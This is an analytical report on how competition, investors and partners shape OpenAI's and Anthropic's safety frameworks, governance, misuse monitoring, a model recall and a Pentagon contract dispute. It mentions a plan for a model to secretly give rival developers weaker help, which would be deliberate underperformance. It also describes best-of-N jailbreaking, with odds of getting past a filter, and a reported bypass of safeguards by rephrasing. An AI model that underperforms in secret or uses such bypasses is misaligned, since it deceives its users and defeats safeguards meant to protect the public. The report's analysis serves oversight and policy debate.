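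Both chief executives, Altman and Amodei, describe competition as the obstacle to slowing down. Altman discussed a pause with his staff in September and wanted to coordinate it with rival labs. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and wants a law that would bind every American lab. They might be leaving partners out, since chief executives seldom complain about their largest customers in public. But a lab that was mainly worried about its partners could ask them for more time. Altman and Amodei have been trying to get their rivals to hold back too, which a lab has to do if its main worry is competition.

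## Whether written commitments and governing boards hold against commercial pressure

A lab can try to protect its safety work from commercial pressure by writing down in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerous, and by giving final authority to people whom investors and partners can't remove. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried both methods, and both have since rewritten some of their rules.

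### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI (2023) described the first version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, as "a living document". That version allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower. The second version, from April 2025, dropped the low and medium ratings. OpenAI can now release a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, once the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

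The old and new tests are fairly similar, because both concern the risk that remains after safeguards. A new clause about competitors was a bigger change. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could help.

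OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to this clause. The company must confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that looser safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn that standards could fall across the industry if several labs measure risk relative to their competitors. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60, OpenAI could stop only 61 and still be more protective than the rival. If every lab had such a clause, the least careful one would set the minimum for the rest. The condition about overall risk should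 prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. The passage describing this is less noticed than the clause about rivals, but it could have a similar effect. It covers the group's ordinary review and doesn't repeat that clause's conditions.

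Neither passage gives a partner any right to ask for weaker safeguards. Partners could still have an indirect influence, because a cloud marketplace that sells several labs' models makes it easy for customers to switch from a model that refuses too many requests. There is no public evidence that OpenAI added the clause for this reason.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 Astra was approaching that level in cybersecurity and OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Because the halt requirement was close to taking effect, OpenAI had an obvious temptation to weaken it in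 the rewrite.

Most of the changes OpenAI described that autumn tightened its safety practices. They came after an accident, while its commercial commitments were as large as ever. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use, "an aspirational north star", so this was not yet a firm promise.

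### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

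Anthropic replaced the promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove it could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models existed by the time they ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the protections it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights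 "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which counts in its favour.

Anthropic spoke more bluntly about competition to the press. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation.

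Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The old promise was less binding than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

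Anthropic delayed its next training run in November even though the promise was no longer in place. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did, and the delay counts against that reading. But no published rule required the delay, so whether Anthropic delays another run will depend on what its leaders think at the time.

None of these explanations mentions Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The partnerships may still be indirectly linked to the change through the security of model weights. Claude runs in other companies' data centres, so those companies would also have to meet the highest security standard, and every additional site with a copy gives spies another target. Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason.

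### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

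| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy established methods from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues point out that in other dangerous industries such roles help prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety. They also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" to reserve the right to decide later whether to take important steps like pausing development.

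The scores rate only companies' written policies, so a company could score well and then ignore its own policy. The standard is also demanding for a young industry. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced, and the study seems to have no later edition.

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. The law could still embarrass a company that broke its promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in the documents it covers.

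Both labs have written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and included internal practices that went beyond the law. Calvin calls Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework weaker than the company's main policy because it has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends this document too as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the promises that a state can enforce don't cover the period before release, when a partner's launch date would matter most.

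### Microsoft and OpenAI's board

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board and no vote on its members. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but didn't cite a particular decision about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

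Microsoft learned of OpenAI's decision to dismiss Altman only minutes before the public did. Within three days, Satya Nadella had announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. The board agreed to Altman's return within five days of dismissing him. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024.

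The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back. Many supported him, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But Microsoft made their threat to leave much more credible. It could offer them salaries and computers, and it already held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same work there. The board still had all its legal powers, but using them might have left it in charge of a company with almost no staff.

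This is the clearest public case of a partner helping to overturn a decision by a lab's governing body. It fits resource dependence theory well, since Microsoft's influence came from what it could provide. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Microsoft was trying to keep a valuable team together and isn't known to have asked for less testing.

OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation kept its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The foundation held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but it appoints the corporation's directors regardless of its stake. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that, in decisions on safety and security, the directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

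This strict rule gives the directors a legal answer to a partner that complains about a delay, but it applies only if they recognise that a decision is about safety. At first nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The rule also wouldn't keep OpenAI's employees there if most of them threatened to leave again, and they could now choose among several rich competitors even if Microsoft made no offer.

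### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus describes a more elaborate arrangement, with five classes of common stock. The public can buy only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
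| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Of the seven directors, the founders can choose the three elected by general vote, and the trust elects the other four. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. The trustees choose their successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

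After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%. Together they owned slightly more of Anthropic than Microsoft owned of OpenAI in 2025, but they had no say over directors. Even if they sold their Class N shares to unaffiliated buyers, which generally converts the shares to Class A, all the Class A shares together would carry less than half the vote.

The trust is entitled to appoint a majority of the board, but in October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The board could therefore have split three against three, with the chief executive casting the deciding vote. The trust's three directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. They have plenty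 of experience in resisting business partners, but none became known for work on AI safety.

The trust can also lose its power altogether. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an earlier "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without its trustees' consent. NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. This protects the trust better from investors, because any one founder can block its dissolution.

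The trust has less protection from the founders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". At OpenAI in 2023, employees and a popular chief executive defeated the board even though they had no such legal means to override it.

### What a partner can do without a vote

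These rules prevent a partner from electing its own directors, voting down a delay or taking the company over. The partner's other influence comes mostly from its contracts with the company. Zinner notes that suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw funding, which delivery milestones unlock payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

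Computing power is the most important source of commercial pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the October prospectus. A supplier that has signed a lease can't simply refuse to deliver because it dislikes a safety decision. But when Anthropic needs more chips than it has ordered, the supplier can serve another customer first without having to explain why.

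A cloud provider can also put less effort into selling Claude, perhaps by recommending its own model to new customers. If that cost Anthropic a tenth of its marketplace sales, Anthropic would lose about $800 million a quarter, assuming marketplaces still bring in 48% of its revenue. The provider could do this without breaching its contract, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was punishing Anthropic or making an ordinary change in sales strategy. But the provider would lose its fees on those sales and harm a company it partly owns, so it would do this on purpose only to get something it badly wanted.

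The partners' conditional funding has become less important. Fortune reported that in April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Just before Anthropic's listing, $20 billion was still subject to conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares, which counted towards its promise and reduced the remainder to $10 billion. The chip maker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and paid half at the listing.

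Anthropic swapped $12.5 billion that it might have received later for cash it already has. Google and AMD can no longer make that money depend on Anthropic's performance. They were among seven companies, most of them suppliers, that bought Class N shares in the private sale. The sale gave partners a larger financial interest in Anthropic's success but reduced their ability to withhold money.

### A share price that moves every day

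The stock market listing on 19 November had a similarly mixed effect. It was the largest ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees from the listing and the private sale. Its contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The new money would cover those payments even without revenue from customers, so the company could withstand losing a partner's goodwill for a while.

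The listing also gave the founders more power over investors. Before it, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director. That seat no longer exists, and the founders, with their 50.1%, now decide every seat that the trust doesn't fill. Investors who object to a delayed model therefore can't vote out the people who delayed it.

Shareholders can still sell, which affects almost everyone at Anthropic. NPR puts the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, although early employees probably own far more than recent ones. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day they closed at $88.91, a paper loss of roughly $20 billion for the employees as a group.

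Tallarita expects the share price to react when Anthropic makes a safety decision that is bad for profits, which would give investors a reason to apply pressure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the new wealth will raise the "sense of stakes" inside the company. Employees already owned valuable shares before the listing, but now they can check the price at any time and, within limits, sell. An employee deciding whether a test result is worrying enough to delay a release may know how much money a delay could cost.

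At the opening ceremony, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would resist both business and political pressure. Investors took the November delay calmly, but withholding a finished model for a year while competitors sold theirs would be a much better test of that promise. OpenAI doesn't yet face pressure from stock market investors. In June 2026 it filed preliminary papers to go public, but Altman said in September that it had postponed the listing.

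### Evaluators inside the labs

Frameworks and boards depend on people inside the company to report problems honestly. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders in to check. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

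| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who works inside | Six METR employees | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Can the lab block a report? | No | The organisations publish independently |
| What the lab can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR has already shown some independence. Mowshowitz reports that it questioned a risk report's methodology while agreeing that the risk was low.

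The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound slightly stronger than it is, because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only report what it finds. If METR concluded that a model needed another month of tests, Anthropic could release it anyway and face criticism. The prospect of that criticism may be enough to deter a careless decision, especially now that investors and journalists would read the report.

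Embedded evaluators could also supply evidence that most arguments about partnerships lack. Someone with an employee's access might see a message from a cloud provider asking for an earlier launch, and whether the safety staff objected. But a lab would probably call the terms of a contract with Amazon or Microsoft confidential. An evaluator might therefore be free to publish that OpenAI had shortened a test, but not which partner had asked for it. At OpenAI, a requested delay could also hold a report back until after the launch it describes.

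## Who controls the safeguards once a model is in another company's product

Once another company builds a lab's model into its own software, the lab's say over how people use the model depends on who operates each safeguard. The lab could keep all its safety staff, delay every release that failed a test, and still have little say over what the partner's customers do with the model. Evaluators who work inside the lab can watch it test the model, but they may see little of how those customers use it.

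### Six layers of protection

The table lists the safeguards in a typical integrated product and who normally operates them, with Claude as the main example.

| Layer | What it does | Who normally operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests | The lab |
| The lab's filters | Check requests and answers as they pass through | The lab, including on partners' clouds |
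| The partner's instructions and filters | Tell the model what the product is for and block what the partner doesn't want | The partner; the customer's administrator decides who has access |
| Usage monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns across many requests | The lab, the cloud provider or the customer, depending on the contract |
| Incident reporting | Gets news of a failure to someone who can fix it | Whoever finds the failure |
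| Withdrawal | Takes the model out of use | The lab for everyone; the partner for its own product; the administrator for one organisation |

Anthropic keeps control of training and of its own filters. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's usage policy and real-time filters cover all traffic to its most capable models, including requests through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Business customers can't adjust these filters. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic sets their scope and sensitivity, and so decides what counts as acceptable risk for research and security teams around the world, with no real public governance. Forrester advises businesses to run their own filters for anything else they want to catch.

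Monitoring and incident reporting are harder for a lab to control, because they depend on records and people outside the company.

### Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude*, explains that when Copilot sends a request to Claude, the data leaves Microsoft's cloud and goes to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States. OpenAI's models for Copilot run in Azure, Microsoft's own cloud.

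At first, customers who wanted Claude in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's own commercial terms. Office 365 for IT Pros complained in *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) that audit records gave too little detail when Copilot's research agent used Claude, and thought Microsoft had rushed the feature out. In January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft "subprocessor", a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft now applies its own product terms and data protection agreement to Claude.

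Microsoft could then treat Claude as part of its own service, and it turned Claude on by default for most business customers. Microsoft says this gives them a choice of models. Berry thinks it also wants to depend less on OpenAI and to control access to competing models through Copilot.

Microsoft kept Claude off by default in the UK, the EU and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. It promises to process European customers' data inside its EU Data Boundary, but Claude runs outside that boundary. Administrators in those countries can turn Claude on. Microsoft's US government clouds don't offer Claude because it lacked the security certification they require.

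Microsoft has since loosened the European default. A separate setting lets Copilot use Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, and Microsoft turns it on by default for European accounts created after 25 March 2026, though administrators can turn it off. The processing still takes place outside the boundary. According to the Microsoft notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, this use of Claude began on 4 May for customers who kept the default.

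Berry notes that administrators who turn Claude off also lose Copilot Cowork and the AI in SharePoint, because neither feature offers an alternative model. The partner sets these defaults, which have more to do with privacy than with catastrophic risk but largely determine how many people use a lab's model.

#### What each company can observe

Microsoft runs the product, so it knows which account sent a request and which documents Copilot drew on. Anthropic processes the text Copilot sends to its servers, but it probably knows much less about the user. Copilot shows users a label when it uses Claude, although Berry found that some features don't make clear which model they use.

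This division could help someone who spreads a harmful project over several accounts. Microsoft is better placed to notice that the accounts belong together, and Anthropic to recognise what the project is. They may have to share information to catch it, but a promise of confidentiality to customers limits how much they can share.

If Anthropic insists on storing the data from one of its newest models, Microsoft labels that model a "preview" and leaves it off by default everywhere. Anthropic's own terms then apply, and it handles the data independently of Microsoft. Microsoft's documentation doesn't name the models, but the description fits Anthropic's Fable series, which began in June 2026 with a rule that many business customers disliked.

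### The conflict over stored conversations

Large firms often negotiate "zero data retention", under which the AI company keeps no record of their requests after answering them. Anthropic ended this option for Fable 5. From 9 June, it required 30 days' storage of all prompts and responses on every platform, even for customers with existing zero-retention agreements.

Anthropic argued that it can't detect some attacks by looking at one request at a time. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If a filter stops each version 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 versions will get at least one through about 95% of the time. The filter checks each request separately, whereas a system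 with stored records can detect that one account has asked for the same thing 300 times.

Stored records also help detect the use of stolen passwords. A thief using a bank's account might make no single request that looks dangerous, but the account's pattern of activity would change. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company had seen involved stolen business credentials.

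Under the rule, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. For customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the data stays with the cloud provider.

Many customers still objected, because their contracts, professional rules or privacy laws restrict who may hold their clients' information. The objection is reasonable even for those who trust Anthropic, because "data retained is data that can leak," as Runtime's *Anthropic's Fable a cautionary tale* puts it. Runtime cites a report in The Verge that Microsoft immediately restricted its own employees' access to Fable 5. Microsoft was selling the model to others through its cloud marketplace at the time.

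#### How customers changed the rule

The rule lasted less than three months in its original form. In August, OpenAI announced a way to monitor its frontier models for misuse without keeping customers' conversations. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch*.

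At the start of September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search those records for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider bills for storage.

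Anthropic planned to introduce the new system in phases from the autumn, and it let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the system was ready. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else.

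| Arrangement for Fable | Who keeps the conversations | Who reviews warnings | Can monitoring compare requests over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day storage (the default) | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Yes |
| Temporary zero retention | Nobody, for monitoring purposes | Nobody reviews stored conversations; real-time filters still run | No |
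| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer's own staff | Yes |

The temporary arrangement is the clearest loss of protection. Anthropic had argued that monitoring needed stored data, then exempted some customers from data storage for months. It limited the exception to eligible organisations and their internal uses, and kept the right to withdraw it. Terrorists are also less likely to be using a bank's internal software than an anonymous account. But Anthropic also lets the makers of certain products built on Claude pass the exception on to their own business customers, whom Anthropic can observe less directly.

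The permanent arrangement is harder to judge. If a criminal steals a bank's password, the bank's security team is the right group to warn and may act faster than Anthropic could. But the warning goes to the wrong people if those in charge of the account are misusing the model. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't explain whether its systems could connect two halves of an attack when a different customer holds the records of each half.

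Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, concludes that business customers are beginning to influence how labs design their safeguards. That seems right, and Anthropic's decision to drop the requirement is stronger evidence of commercial pressure on a specific safeguard than anything in the public record about release dates. It is weaker evidence about partnerships, because direct customers also objected and OpenAI was offering an alternative. Microsoft was a dissatisfied customer, but its cloud business, like Amazon's and Google's, also worked with Anthropic on the replacement.

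The cost to Anthropic is uncertain. In an August risk report, the company acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus also discusses Fable's retention problems. Mowshowitz counts them among the reasons growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 but gives no figure for lost sales. The unpopular Opus models and OpenAI's Astra affected the same quarter, so the slowdown doesn't show how much this rule alone cost.

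### Recalling two models in June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was an unplanned test of whether a lab can take a model back from its partners. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, was available only to approved partners.

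Amazon's reported bypass of Fable's safeguards, which preceded the order, also tested incident reporting. Fortune (2026) relays media reports that Amazon's researchers only had to rephrase a question, and that they took the finding to the White House. Even a lab that promises to pass on news of failures can't control where a partner takes its own findings. The reports don't establish whether Amazon's interests as an investor, reseller and competitor influenced its actions, and it may simply have thought the flaw was dangerous.

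Tech Jacks Solutions counts four platforms that lost the models: Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Businesses that had built Fable into their work lost access the same day, without notice. Offering the model through three other companies' clouds had not made it noticeably harder to withdraw.

Customers could fall back on older versions of Claude. The order did not cover Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which ran Claude Code, the company's fast-growing programming tool, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Copilot also offered Sonnet and Opus, according to Berry's description, which he updated on the day of the order. Most people using Claude in Microsoft's office software probably noticed nothing. The withdrawn models returned on 1 July, 19 days later, according to a Lawfare analysis of the government's new powers over AI releases.

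The episode is encouraging about the technical side of a recall, but the conditions were favourable. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few products can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would disrupt far more work, and partners would have stronger reasons to ask for a delay. The government had also ordered the withdrawal, so Anthropic did not have to argue with its resellers over whether it was necessary.

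A technology licence would make recalling a model even harder. If OpenAI wanted to withdraw a model that Microsoft had licensed, it might need the agreement of Microsoft, which had already put GPT-4 into Bing against OpenAI's advice. Unlike a government, a lab worried about its own model can't order both companies to stop using it.

### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department was about whether a supplier may set any limits on how a customer uses its product. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

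Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

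The lost contract was worth about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The declaration could cost Anthropic more, because it also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors can still use it for other clients, but many would probably find it simpler to buy one model for everything. There is no published figure for how much business Anthropic has lost this way.

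#### What each side argues

The government wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. There is a serious case for this, since elected officials and courts, unlike a private company, answer to the public for how the military behaves. An army also has reason to avoid depending on a tool that its maker might restrict during an operation.

The appeals court accepted a version of this last concern. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work. The department feared the same control over training that lets a lab keep its safeguards in other companies' products. Anthropic later made such fears easier to believe with its short-lived plan for Fable to secretly give developers of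 rival models weaker help.

Anthropic stated its two restrictions openly in a contract. A supplier that wanted to sabotage its customer would have no reason to announce which uses it opposed, or to lose the contract over them. In its request for a new hearing, Anthropic argued that the court's reasoning gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that the department had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

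Anthropic's refusal gave limited protection. Contract terms are a weak safeguard if the lab can't see what the customer is doing, and Amodei had conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Claude in a deadly strike. The Pentagon can also use other companies' models for the work Anthropic declined. Anthropic did keep the ability to decide that its own model wouldn't do that work, and it accepted a real loss to do so.

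#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other declaration, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. That ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

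On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the declaration survives, other labs will know that a lab that refuses a government's terms can lose its contractors' business as well as the government contract.
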